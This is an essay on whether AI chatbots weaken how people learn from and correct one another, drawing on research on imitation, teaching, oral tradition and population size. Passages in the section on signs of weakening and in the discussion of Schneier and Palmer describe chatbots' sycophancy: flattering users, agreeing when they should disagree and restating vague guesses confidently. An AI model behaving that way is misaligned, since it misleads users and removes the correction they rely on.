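# Does generative AI weaken the ways people learn from and correct one another?

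## What it means to learn from and correct one another

People learn most of what they know from other people. They watch, ask, copy and listen, and others correct them when they make mistakes. Since November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the first mass-market AI chatbot, people have also been able to type a question into a program and get a written reply within seconds. Some researchers argue that such products draw people away from the exchanges through which a community teaches its members and catches their mistakes. Others see chatbots as another way to pass on what people know, like writing, or think the effect depends on how people use them.

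A person may learn less, people may turn to one another less, and a culture may pass on less. The dispute often conflates these three changes, but one can happen without the others. For example, someone who stops asking colleagues may learn more than before from a different source, and an old skill can die out in an office where everyone talks all day.

### Learning alone and learning from others

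Individual learning means finding something out by one's own trial, observation or reasoning. A man who has never cooked dried kidney beans might try a long soak, a short one, or an afternoon on low heat. This is a poor way to learn to cook them, because beans that have simmered without first being boiled hard can make a person violently ill a few hours later, and by then he may well blame something else he ate.

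Suppose instead that he watches his neighbour, who throws out the soaking water and boils her beans hard before turning down the heat. This is social learning, which means learning that draws on what others do, say or make. He benefits because learning from someone more experienced saves time and energy and lowers risk, a point *Social learning through associative processes* makes about animals in general. A week later the neighbour looks into his pot, sees that it is barely steaming, and tells him to turn up the heat.

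Watching a neighbour make a pot, copying her and being corrected by her are different kinds of social learning. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) follows an older division into three kinds. In observational learning, the learner only watches what someone does. In imitation, he also tries to reproduce it. In interactive learning, both parties are present at once and each gives and receives information. A learner can observe or imitate his neighbour from a video, but she has to see his pot to correct him.

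A correction can also change what someone does without teaching them a skill. *Cultural diffusion dynamics depend on behavioural production rules* distinguishes acquiring a new behaviour, as when a cockatoo learns from its companions to open rubbish bins, from using known behaviours differently, as when a stickleback picks the feeder with more fish around it. If the neighbour remarks that one tastes a dish before serving it to guests, the man learns no new technique, because he already knew how to taste. The remark changes what he does and what he thinks others expect of him.

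Cultural learning is the kind of social learning by which a group passes on and keeps its skills, beliefs and norms. If the man copies the method once and never cooks again, he has learned socially but not passed the method on. If he shows a flatmate, and tenants in the building still boil their beans hard years after the neighbour has moved away, the method has become part of a culture. Biologists call transmission from parent to child vertical, from an older to a younger and often unrelated individual oblique, and between peers horizontal. When each generation also adds to what it receives, the result is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and skill beyond what one person could invent alone. A group can also pass on mistakes, such as a groundless rule about salt from the same neighbour. *A deepening understanding of animal culture suggests lessons for conservation*, which sets out these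 routes, notes that socially learnt behaviour can be helpful, useless or harmful to those who adopt it.

Whether learning from a chatbot counts as social learning depends on the definition. The usual definition in animal research, which the conservation paper repeats, covers learning from another animal "or its products". That includes learning from a cookbook and, arguably, from a program built out of human writing. By contrast, *Learning from others is good, with others is better* gives reading a history book as an example of learning alone. Sahin, in an essay on language models and cultural evolution, thinks the division between social and non-social learning has blurred and needs new definitions. The broad definition is useful because it doesn't treat learning from a chatbot as a loss of social learning simply because the chatbot is not a person. A critic has to identify something that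 people used to do for one another and now do less.

### The social feedback loop

Much of what a critic could point to lies in a cycle, the social feedback loop:

1. Someone acts or speaks in view of others. The man puts his pot on the stove while the neighbour is in the room.
2. They respond. She tells him to turn it up, though a raised eyebrow might have done the job.
3. The person revises what he did, or defends it and finds out whether the defence holds.
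4. Others can now learn the revised version from him. The next time he cooks, his flatmate sees a pot at a rolling boil.

*Cultural diffusion dynamics* describes social learning as circular, because people must acquire a behaviour before they can produce it, and others can acquire it from them only if they produce it where it can be observed. Besides correcting individual mistakes, responses such as approval, disapproval, inclusion and exclusion strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that, over time, these responses stabilise a group's norms. The same responses can stabilise bad norms, and a confident group will sometimes correct the only member who was right.

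Ferrarotti and colleagues describe mutual learning with two rules, which they devised for AI programs that learn from each other but which also apply to people in a kitchen. The first rule is that each learner's next state, *h*, depends on what the learner observes directly, *e*, and on what the learner receives from other people, *d*, so new *h* = *f*(*e*, *d*). The second is that *d* itself depends on the current states of everyone in the group, which makes each person's learning an input to everyone else's. If the man improves his method in private, his own *h* changes, but the improvement doesn't enter anyone else's *d* until he cooks or talks in front of them.

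An exchange like this does more than answer the question. The neighbour learns that beginners don't know about the boil, which she had stopped thinking of as knowledge, and she will explain it better next time. Her son, doing homework at the table, picks up the warning without asking. People can learn a behaviour by watching what happens to someone else, without practice or reward of their own. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* adds that they learn better when the person they watch resembles them, which makes a fumbling beginner a fairly good model for another beginner. The remark about tasting enforces a norm. The two neighbours also become slightly closer, and the next question will be easier to ask. If she writes the boiling time on a card and tapes it to the cupboard, she also leaves a record for people she will never meet.

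Economists would call part of this a learning externality, which is a benefit to others from one person's learning that the person isn't rewarded for. The man asked because he wanted dinner. He had no reason to consider the son's education or the card on the cupboard when he decided whether to knock on her door, and he would have no reason to consider them when deciding to ask a machine instead.

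### What a chatbot does differently

A generative AI chatbot is a program that composes new text in reply to what a user types. It runs on a large language model, which *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes as a function that takes a string of words and gives a probability for each word that could come next. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then train it to give good responses, using sample questions with ideal answers and automatic graders. The result is an answer on demand, a reply that an AI product gives one user immediately and in private. The man can get one at midnight without owing a favour or looking foolish to someone he will see again. He probably pays nothing for it, since only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users has a paid plan. But the son at the table doesn't hear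 the answer, the neighbour doesn't learn what puzzles beginners, and nobody puts a card up on the cupboard. The only record is in the man's account and with the company, which may train later models on it unless he has opted out.

This breaks the loop only partly. He can describe his pot to the chatbot, or send a photograph, and get a correction that he acts on, so response and revision survive in some form, but he no longer acts in view of other people. It is up to him whether others learn the revised version. If he cooks for friends the next day, they may pick up the chatbot's advice from him just as they would have picked up the neighbour's. Recommender systems on social media filter and pass along what other people have made, whereas language models, according to *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), alter the content of social learning itself.

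ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to OpenAI figures that DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed from Bloomberg on December 3, 2026. One person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, so the number of separate people is probably somewhat lower.

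Users want information, instruction or advice in nearly half of their ChatGPT messages. OpenAI sorts a monthly sample of a million messages from adults on individual plans. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reported that practical guidance was the largest category in September 2026, at 28.1%. This category includes how-to advice, tutoring, health and fitness questions and requests for ideas, so not all of it is teaching. Another fifth of messages sought information, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*. The best figure for tutoring and teaching alone is older, from Chatterji and colleagues, who put it at about 10% of messages in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI has since restated its series, and Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, warns that the new numbers do not line up exactly with the old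 ones, so the two should not be read as a trend. None of these shares measure how many of the questions would otherwise have gone to a neighbour, to a search engine or to nobody.

### Six signs of weakening

If answers on demand were weakening cultural learning, there should be observable signs of the damage, and six are worth checking.

1. People ask one another less. Help-seeking, which means turning to another person for an answer, advice or feedback, falls among colleagues, classmates or strangers on a forum.
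2. Shared stores of knowledge shrink. Fewer people write the public answers, encyclopedia articles and manuals that anyone can consult later.
3. Individuals retain less. When researchers take the AI away and test people, those who learned with it know or can do less than comparable people who learned without it.
4. Experts teach novices less. Firms take on fewer trainees, or senior staff hand them less of the work from which they used to learn.
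5. Errors go uncorrected. False claims and bad methods last longer, or travel further, before anyone objects.
6. Variety falls. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of ideas, wording or methods across a group, and it can happen even while each piece of work gets better.

The list covers more than passing on knowledge. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) divides AI's influence on culture into the generation, transmission and selection of cultural traits. Asking, records, memory and teaching involve transmission. Correction is a form of selection, and variety reflects how many different things people generate.

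Two of the signs depend on how a particular product behaves. Retention depends on whether AI is a substitute, which lowers the return to a person's own learning effort, or a complement, which raises it. A man who can always ask for the boiling time gains little by memorising it. If he asks why beans need the boil, and the explanation helps him with the next unfamiliar ingredient, an hour of practice becomes more useful to him. Correction is at risk from sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when it should disagree. Such a system might praise the man's beans when they are bad, but his neighbour has eaten bad beans and has no reason to flatter him.

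Any one of the signs can appear for harmless reasons. Colleagues may ask each other fewer questions because they take the trivial ones elsewhere and spend the time saved on hard ones. A person may remember less because he has better sources to consult. Variety falls whenever a good method replaces worse ones. If every tenant in a building starts boiling kidney beans hard, their cooking becomes both more uniform and safer. A drop in corrections could mean that people let mistakes pass or that they make fewer of them.

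Raw counts can also mislead when there is nothing to compare them with. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT conversations that volunteers in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026, found that users reacted to the answer in only 19% of conversations about politics, and asked for evidence in 0.22%. These figures describe how people treat chatbots, but without knowing how often people ask their friends for evidence, we can't tell whether they have become less critical.

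Researchers need to look at these signs together, in the same group of people where possible, and compare them with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. If programmers ask each other fewer questions but know as much as before and their public manuals keep growing, they are still passing on knowledge, but in a different way. If they ask less, remember less and write less down, the change is much harder to explain as harmless, because newcomers then have nobody to ask and nothing to look up except the chatbot.

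## How imitation, speech and institutions shaped human thinking

The neighbour who boils her beans hard uses a method that somebody discovered long before she was born. Other people copied it, and by the time it reached her, nobody could say where it came from. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares young children with great apes, calls this process the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, he and Cathal O'Madagain describe how cumulative culture grows as each generation keeps the better modifications and drops the inferior ones. Tomasello thinks that many animals invent things but mostly don't copy accurately enough to preserve an invention until someone improves it.

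### Copying actions and copying results

Someone who watches a neighbour open a jar can imitate her movements or try to get the same result his own way. Psychologists call the second approach emulation. Tomasello and two colleagues compared chimpanzees with children in *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005). The chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results they had seen, while the children often reproduced the actions.

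This difference can make children look foolish, because they may copy steps that visibly do nothing. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and 16 Scottish nursery children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator pushed a tool into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, then opened a door at the front and pulled the reward out with the tool. One box was opaque, and the other was identical but clear, so anyone could see that the first step did nothing. Among chimpanzees who began with the opaque box, a median of 59% of tool insertions went into the useless hole, and this fell to 6% with the clear box. Among children who began with the opaque box, the figure went from 71% to 80%, a difference small enough to be chance. The experimenter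 had told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room before they tried.

The chimpanzees did better on this box, but many useful techniques work in ways people can't see. Boiling kidney beans hard, for example, destroys a toxin invisibly. A child who left out every step she couldn't explain would sometimes leave out one that mattered.

*'Over-imitation'*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reviews 54 studies of needless copying. Some of the evidence suggests that children misjudge causes, assuming that any deliberate act has an effect. In one experiment, five-year-olds copied useless actions on a second container when a bridge joined it to the container with the prize, but not when the experimenters had broken the connection. Other evidence suggests that children think they are learning a rule. In an experiment by Nielsen and Blank, children watched two adults open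 a box, one with needless steps and one without, and then copied whichever adult stayed and handed them the box. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) found that children criticise a puppet for leaving out the needless steps, though less often when the puppet acts in a different context.

Hoehl and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning and social motives both contribute to copying, and they suspect that playful laboratory settings inflate the rates. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports the behaviour outside the laboratory too, in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment. If children copy partly because they are looking for rules, they learn what their group expects along with the technique.

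It is less certain how much cumulative culture depends on imitation. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* describes children who reproduced a design without seeing anyone make it. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* discusses an experiment in which Dean and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The harder solutions spread only among the children. But the children also taught one another and shared their rewards, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of imitation.

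de Saint-Laurent (2015), in *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, objects that Tomasello understates the social skills of other apes. Researchers have also found rich traditions in birds and whales, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cumulative Culture*. Still, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review that disputes much of Tomasello's theory, grants that nobody has yet shown apes copying steps they can see are useless.

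### Mime, stories and records

The psychologist Merlin Donald places imitation in a history spanning the past two million years. In his *Précis of Origins of the modern mind*, he argues that humans went through three transitions in that time, each of which added a new way of representing reality and a new form of culture.

Donald starts from the ape mind, which he calls episodic because it handles events well as they happen but can't rehearse them at will. The first transition added mimetic skill, the ability to use the whole body to represent something. It lets a person practise a throw without a target, or slow the movement down for a child. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* treats this kind of demonstration as the step that separates human teaching from teaching in other animals. Mimetic culture could spread skills and rituals without speech. Spoken language then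 produced what Donald calls mythic culture, in which people explain their world through stories. Theoretic culture came last, and it stores knowledge outside the body in writing, diagrams and other symbols.

A review of Donald's later book *A Mind So Rare* dates the mimetic stage to between about 2 million and 400,000 years ago and the start of the mythic stage to about 500,000 years ago. *Thought-Shapers Embedded* points out that each stage keeps the abilities of the earlier ones. For example, a trainee surgeon reads the textbook and hears about operations that went wrong, but she also learns by watching other surgeons' hands.

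Mime leaves no fossils, so the evidence for a long period without language is indirect. *Communication for collaborative computation* bases its case on dates. Complex toolmaking, big-game hunting and control of fire began to appear as early as two million years ago, and all were present by about one million years ago. Even the earlier of the usual estimates places the origin of language around half a million years ago. If these dates are roughly right, people accumulated culture for hundreds of thousands of years before they had language.

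### What talk adds to watching

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, measured what each kind of communication contributes. They gave 184 University of St Andrews students granite hammerstones and lumps of flint and asked them to strike off sharp flakes, as human ancestors did 2.5 million years ago. In five-minute lessons, a trained experimenter taught the first student in each chain, who taught the second, and so on for up to ten students. The students produced 6,214 pieces of flint large enough to measure.

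Each chain used one of five ways of learning. These are the estimates for the first student in a chain:

| What the pupil had to go on | Total quality of flakes | Share of flakes usable | Chance that a blow gave a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor's finished flakes | 13.0 | 55% | 3% |
| Watching the tutor | 15.7 | 58% | 4% |
| A tutor who could also slow down and adjust the pupil's grip | 15.4 | 72% | 6% |
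| The same, with gestures | 19.8 | 72% | 7% |
| The same, with gestures and speech | 23.6 | 73% | 10% |

Students who watched someone make stone flakes learned little more than those who only looked at finished ones. The blow is fast, and an onlooker can't easily tell which details matter. Tutors who were allowed to talk could use terms such as "platform angle", the angle at the edge where the hammerstone lands. Morgan and colleagues suggest that such terms divide the task into parts and give pupils words they can use when they teach others.

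The advantage shrank along the chains, and by the fifth student performance was much the same in every condition. Tutors who could talk said less further down the chain, and more of what they said was wrong. Knowledge of the angle was lost quickly, while advice about the edge lasted longer. Morgan and colleagues attribute the loss to the short lessons and expect that time to practise between lessons would have preserved more.

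Motivation may explain some of the gap between watching and teaching. Tutors in the three teaching conditions earned more if their pupils did well, whereas tutors whom pupils could only watch earned money for their own flakes. The experiment also doesn't show that speech can replace gestures, because the tutors who talked could gesture too. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, tested speech alone, and those pupils did worse than pupils taught with gestures alone or with both. They infer that speech may have evolved for reasons unrelated to toolmaking. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, compared imitation, gesture and speech in thirty novices and favour the hypothesis that the two are linked. These experiments support the narrower claim that talk helps most when the teacher can also point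 and show.

Talk also lets the pupil respond to the teacher. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse and colleagues, 2015) examined recordings of everyday conversation in twelve languages and found that someone stopped to sort out a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. Linguists call this repair. A listener who caught nothing says "huh?", one who missed a name says "who?", and one who is nearly sure asks the speaker to confirm a guess. People tend to make the most specific request they can, which saves the speaker work and shows where the explanation failed.

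People also enforce norms by talking, often when the offender is out of earshot. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, analysed 308 conversations among foragers in the Kalahari. They enforced norms largely through mockery, complaints and pointed jokes. Several people often joined in, so no single critic had to bear the offender's resentment. Gossip can punish someone whom nobody would dare to confront, but it can just as easily punish someone who did nothing wrong.

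### Remembering without writing

In societies without writing, knowledge survives only in living people and changes as they do. Albert Lord, a scholar of oral poetry, described in *The Singer of Tales* (1960) how epic singers in Yugoslavia learned their craft. A boy listened to older singers for years, then practised their phrases alone, and finally sang a whole song to an audience that would let him know if his singing was dull. Recordings showed that singers composed as they sang, using a stock of phrases and scenes, although they insisted that they repeated songs word for word. Avdo Međedović, the most gifted of them, heard an unfamiliar song of about 2,300 lines and immediately sang a version of more than 6,000.

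Oral histories shift in the same way. *The Consequences of Literacy* (Goody and Watt, 1963) gives an example from the Gonja people of northern Ghana. Around 1900, British officials wrote down a story in which the founder of the Gonja state had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of its seven divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and in the story the founder had five sons. Each telling had matched the world its listeners knew, so the storytellers weren't necessarily lying. Without the officials' notes, nobody would have had grounds to object. A written record lets later readers correct an account even when everyone agrees on it.

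### Who may teach and who may correct

Apprenticeships, schools and learned societies all bring people together to learn, but they differ in who may teach and who may object.

In *Situated Learning*, Lave and Wenger (1991) describe apprentice tailors in Liberia who started with the last steps of making a garment, hemming cuffs and sewing on buttons. They then learned to sew the pieces together, and only later to cut the cloth, where a mistake ruins the material. By then they had handled hundreds of finished garments. The master could judge their work at each stage by looking at it. Apprentices also learned from one another, but they were in no position to criticize the master's work.

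It also matters which masters a novice can learn from. De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2018), in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*, argue that European guilds helped spread craft knowledge because a boy could train under someone outside his family and then travel as a journeyman, working for other masters. Boys who learned only from their kin might never learn a better technique used two valleys away.

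Schooling separates learning from the work itself. One adult teaches many children of the same age, mostly through talk and text, about things that nobody in the room is doing. This lets a society teach children what most parents don't know. The teacher does most of the correcting, and correcting a classmate's answer during a test counts as cheating.

The scientific societies of the seventeenth century made criticism between equals routine. Members of the Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, performed experiments in front of witnesses, and from 1665 its secretary published a journal in which strangers could read the results and dispute them. Isaac Newton's theory of light and colours reached the society in February 1672, and Robert Hooke, its curator of experiments, attacked it within a week. Newton hated the exchange and did not publish his *Opticks* until 1704, the year after Hooke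 died. Open criticism exposed his ideas to correction, but it may also have delayed the publication of some of them by decades.

Few people could take part in early experimental science. *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) shows how much the early experimenters relied on the word of gentlemen and how they kept the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, a determined critic, outside their circle. The Royal Society elected its first women in 1945.

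### What reading changes in the brain

Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have given humans a brain area for it. Yet readers have one, the visual word form area, which is in the visual system, low on the left side towards the back of the brain. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* describes how Braga and colleagues repeatedly scanned an adult who was learning to read. At first the area responded equally to words, faces and checkerboards, but its response to words grew steadily as the person's reading improved.

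Literacy also changes connections deeper in the brain. In *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, adults took six months of reading lessons. Activity in their visual cortex became more closely coordinated with activity in the midbrain and the thalamus, a relay station for the senses. The change was largest in the people whose reading improved most. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* cites a study that found more grey matter in several brain regions in people who had learned to read as adults than in people who had never learned. The paper's own count of neurons in the hippocampal region, important for memory, showed no difference between men with at least eight years of schooling and men with four or fewer.

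These studies show that a cultural practice can reorganise an adult brain, but not that readers reason better. In *The Psychology of Literacy*, Scribner and Cole (1981) tested this among the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script and learn it from friends and relatives, outside school. Vai who could read only this script did better on tasks close to the way they used it, such as explaining a game to someone in a letter, but showed no general advantage in memory or logic. People who had been to school were better at explaining their reasoning. Some of the effects that scholars had credited to writing therefore probably came from schooling.

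### Whether people inherit imitation or learn it

Although no gene specifies reading, people who learn to read develop a brain area specialized for it. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that imitation, like reading, is an ability people acquire from their culture.

A baby can't see its own face, so how does it know which muscles to move to copy a smile? A common answer is that humans evolved an inborn ability to translate sight into movement. Heyes thinks ordinary associative learning is enough. When the baby smiles, a parent smiles back, so the baby makes the movement and sees a smile together hundreds of times, until one triggers the other. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of her book, calls this associative sequence learning. Mirrors can create the same links, as can games in which everyone claps at once.

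Heyes still gives genes a role. *The cultural evolution of teaching*, which extends the argument to teaching, describes a "genetic starter kit" of social tolerance, attention to other people and strong general learning. According to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, her view is distinctive because it holds that cultural evolution changes how minds work, as well as supplying them with skills and tools.

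Newborns once provided strong evidence that imitation is inherited. Meltzoff and Moore (1977) reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, well before they could have learned to. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 infants four times during their first nine weeks, with eleven different models, and found no reliable imitation. Meltzoff and others replied that the procedure was flawed and that the same data, properly analysed, showed babies copying the tongue movement.

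*What's Special about Human Imitation?* raises another objection. If one general process lies behind all imitation, someone good at one kind should be good at the rest, but the paper finds that success in one domain did not carry over to others. It accepts that Heyes can explain why apes raised among humans imitate better, since people have rewarded them for paying attention. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* lists the usual support for an inherited capacity, including infants' readiness to copy odd actions, but notes that most of this research doesn't directly test for an evolved mechanism.

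The evidence from newborns now looks too weak to establish that imitation is inborn, but Heyes's account still does not easily explain the uneven pattern of success. Both sides accept that children are born unusually interested in other people. But if Heyes is right, children need others to imitate them before they can imitate well, so a society that gave up such exchanges could lose some of its ability to learn as well as particular skills.

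### Tasmania and the size of the group

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that a group can lose skills simply because too few people are learning them. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists find bone tools in the older layers but none from the last 3,500 years or so. Fish bones also disappear from the remains of meals at about the same time. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded.

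In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies fall short of the original, but by luck or insight a few surpass it. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

where *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, *β* is how widely copies vary, *N* is the number of learners and *ε* is a constant of about 0.577. More learners mean more chances that someone will beat the master. The group improves only if *N* is greater than *e* raised to the power (*α*/*β* − *ε*). For a skill with *α*/*β* = 7, that takes about 616 learners. For a harder one with *α*/*β* = 9, it takes about 4,550. A population of a few thousand could therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

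Critics doubt both Henrich's model and the Tasmanian example. *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (Read, 2006) argued that the toolkit suited the way Tasmanians obtained food and that there was no harmful loss to explain. *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (Vaesen et al., 2016) pointed out that hunter-gatherers learn a great deal from their parents, who are seldom the most skilled people in the population. Henrich and his allies answered that children first learn from their parents and later improve by watching experts.

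Comparisons between societies give Henrich some support. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania*, counted fishing tools in ten island societies and found 13 types on Malekula, with about 1,100 people, and 71 in Hawaii, with about 275,000. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups, though they describe earlier tests as conflicting. Better tools can also feed more people, so they may partly explain the larger populations. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* also notes that some models define complexity by the number of parts in a tool and others by how hard the tool is to copy.

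Head count may be the wrong measure of a group's ability to keep cultural variety. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* calculates an effective size instead, and shows that when many people learn from one person, or favour whatever is already common, a big population can keep only as much variety as a much smaller one. More contact between groups doesn't necessarily help, but it does in the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, where groups that have developed separately can combine their inventions when they meet. *The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that foragers had something similar, with small camps whose members moved often and kept ties to people elsewhere. According to the model in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, dividing people into specialised guilds may give a society more skills but also make it more likely to lose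 them, because fewer people know each one.

The Tasmanian case remains unresolved, but few people on either side would expect a difficult skill to survive unless enough people learn it from someone who has it. Human abilities depend on such exchanges, though their form has changed many times, from mime to speech and from the workshop to the classroom and the printed journal. Older forms usually survived within the newer ones, which is why surgeons still learn by watching other surgeons' hands, but some were lost. Printed songbooks made the songs of Yugoslav villages safer, but Lord found that when the books arrived, young singers began to memorise the texts and the skill of composing a song while singing it died out among them. This loss was more specific than the general decay of memory that Plato had expected from writing.

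## The case that answers on demand weaken these exchanges

Some critics of chatbots predict a general decline in thinking, much as Plato did with writing. A narrower argument concerns what happens when someone who would have asked a neighbour asks a program instead:

1. People ask, teach and correct one another largely because someone needs an answer.
2. An answer from an AI product costs less time, effort and embarrassment than one from a person.
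3. So people will ask one another less.
4. Asking a person has by-products, such as what a bystander overhears, and a group that stops asking loses them.
5. Nothing else supplies these by-products at the same scale.
6. So the group learns less, even though each user is better off.

The newsletter writer benarmus argues in *Unconscious Uncoupling* that an internet forum is useless if everyone asks and nobody answers. A chatbot "asks nothing of you: neither reciprocation nor effort", so anyone who came to the forum just for information has a good reason to leave, but each departure leaves fewer people to answer. benarmus adds that a reader who disagrees with a stranger on a forum can post a reply for others to read. Arguing with a chatbot, even for an hour, usually changes nothing about what it tells the next user.

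In *The Social Edge of Intelligence* (2026), an essay in The Ideas Letter, the researcher and activist Bright Simons argues that AI's abilities depend on how well people argue and solve problems together. He imagines training the same kind of model on everything written in Egypt in 3000 BC, then on the writings of Athens in 300 BC, and later those of Baghdad, Florence and the present. The Egyptian model might predict floods and draft letters, but it could not produce a syllogism, because nobody had worked out the idea yet. Each later model would be cleverer because its society had found better ways to reason together. If people now do less of this because they rely on AI, Simons argues, AI will eventually run short of the material that made it capable. He sums up this pattern as "individual gain, collective loss" and calls it the Social Edge Paradox.

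Simons is mainly concerned with AI's own progress and the firms that use it. That part of his case is open to doubt, because developers can also improve models using problems that software grades automatically. His remarks on disagreement are more relevant to the six premises. He thinks that when people ask Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to settle a dispute, they avoid the painful experience of having another person show them they are wrong. The people who ask may therefore lose something, as well as the bystanders.

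Researchers who study culture have made parts of the same case. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) warns that as people grow more dependent on AI, it may increasingly mediate how they create, pass on and select ideas. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* argues that reliance on AI reduces the variety in what people learn from one another, and so slows cumulative culture. Stein (2024) goes much further than the six premises require, warning that chatbots that imitate people could bring "the end of socialization as we know it".

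### Why correct answers would not prevent the loss

This argument does not rely on chatbots giving bad answers. The Rithm Project's *Missed Connections* describes how a casual question about the teats on baby bottles could turn into an invitation for pizza. It concedes that friends' advice was sometimes no better than what AI could offer. On this account, people who ask a chatbot miss out on the practice of needing one another and the friendships that grow out of it.

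Better answers would make premise 3 more likely. If a chatbot kept giving wrong answers about kidney beans, its users would soon go back to asking the neighbour.

Critics often combine this argument with complaints about the quality of chatbots' answers. In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer say that chatbots are sycophantic and restate a user's vague first guess in confident language, where a friend would ask a helpful question. Developers could fix much of this by building chatbots that ask better questions and disagree more often.

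The other problem Schneier and Palmer raise is harder to fix. Language models learn mostly from writing and scripted speech, and have very little access to unscripted conversation, which is most of what people say. For example, people rage at each other online and then make up over the phone, but only the online quarrel is recorded. This supports premise 5. If the neighbour knows things that she and her friends have only said aloud, a model trained on text can't pass them on.

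Objections to AI companions are a separate matter. In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, Helton (2026) considers people who become attached to a chatbot as they would to a friend. Such a person tries to exercise a capacity for mutual care and must fail, because a language model can neither care about her nor receive care for its own sake. Helton compares this to having someone repeatedly block your way on the pavement, and argues that the failure is bad in itself, even if it does no later harm and the chatbot relieves real loneliness. Helton explicitly excludes people who ask ChatGPT for the capital of Manitoba or use it to practise Russian. The argument about friendship could therefore be right even if all six premises about answers on demand were wrong.

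The two arguments do share a concern with reciprocity. *Missing the human in AI* (Monti, Grünloh and Worthington, 2026), a study of the companion chatbot Replika, calls reciprocity with such a product "structurally impossible". Between neighbours, reciprocity has practical uses. A man who owes his neighbour for advice about beans will probably help when she can't work her phone, and each of them learns what the other is good at. *Chatbots and human-human relationships* (Keeler and Murphy, 2026) suggests that chatbots might reduce socialising by giving people some of the benefits of a relationship without the effort of maintaining one. It also suggests that other people might seem less competent by comparison, and that people who rely on chatbots to manage their social lives might get worse at dealing with others. The paper presents these as questions for research.

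### What search engines and textbooks left for people to ask

Textbooks and search engines also save people from having to ask someone. If that were enough to weaken a group, the argument would apply to libraries too. Supporters of the argument need to show that chatbots differ from these older sources in a relevant way.

The most important difference between chatbots and older tools may be how many unusual questions they leave for other people to answer. A textbook answers the questions its author foresaw, and a search engine finds what somebody has already published. Suppose the man's beans have boiled for ten minutes but smell odd, and he wonders whether the chipped enamel in his pot is to blame. He finds nothing that quite fits, so he knocks next door. He could instead give a chatbot all the details and ask as many follow-up questions as he liked. benarmus gives the example of a man with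 an embarrassing medical problem who finds only half-relevant answers on forums, while a chatbot can combine information from many sources into a reply about his case.

Older sources also tended to lead readers back to other people. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that search engines returned a collection of sources that users had to compare and interpret, whereas chatbots usually give a single reply. According to KMWorld's *The ChatGPT ways of knowledge*, following links reminded readers that people produce knowledge by arguing with one another. A search about soaking beans might lead to a forum where two cooks disagree, and the reader could join in. Textbooks don't invite replies, but a whole class reads the same page, so pupils can compare notes and a teacher can report a mistake to the publisher. When a chatbot answers one pupil,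 the rest of the class doesn't see the reply.

This second difference is shrinking, because chatbots now search the web and cite pages, and search engines put AI summaries above their links. Ghosh and colleagues doubt that citations help much, because they think references can reassure users that the system has already done the checking.

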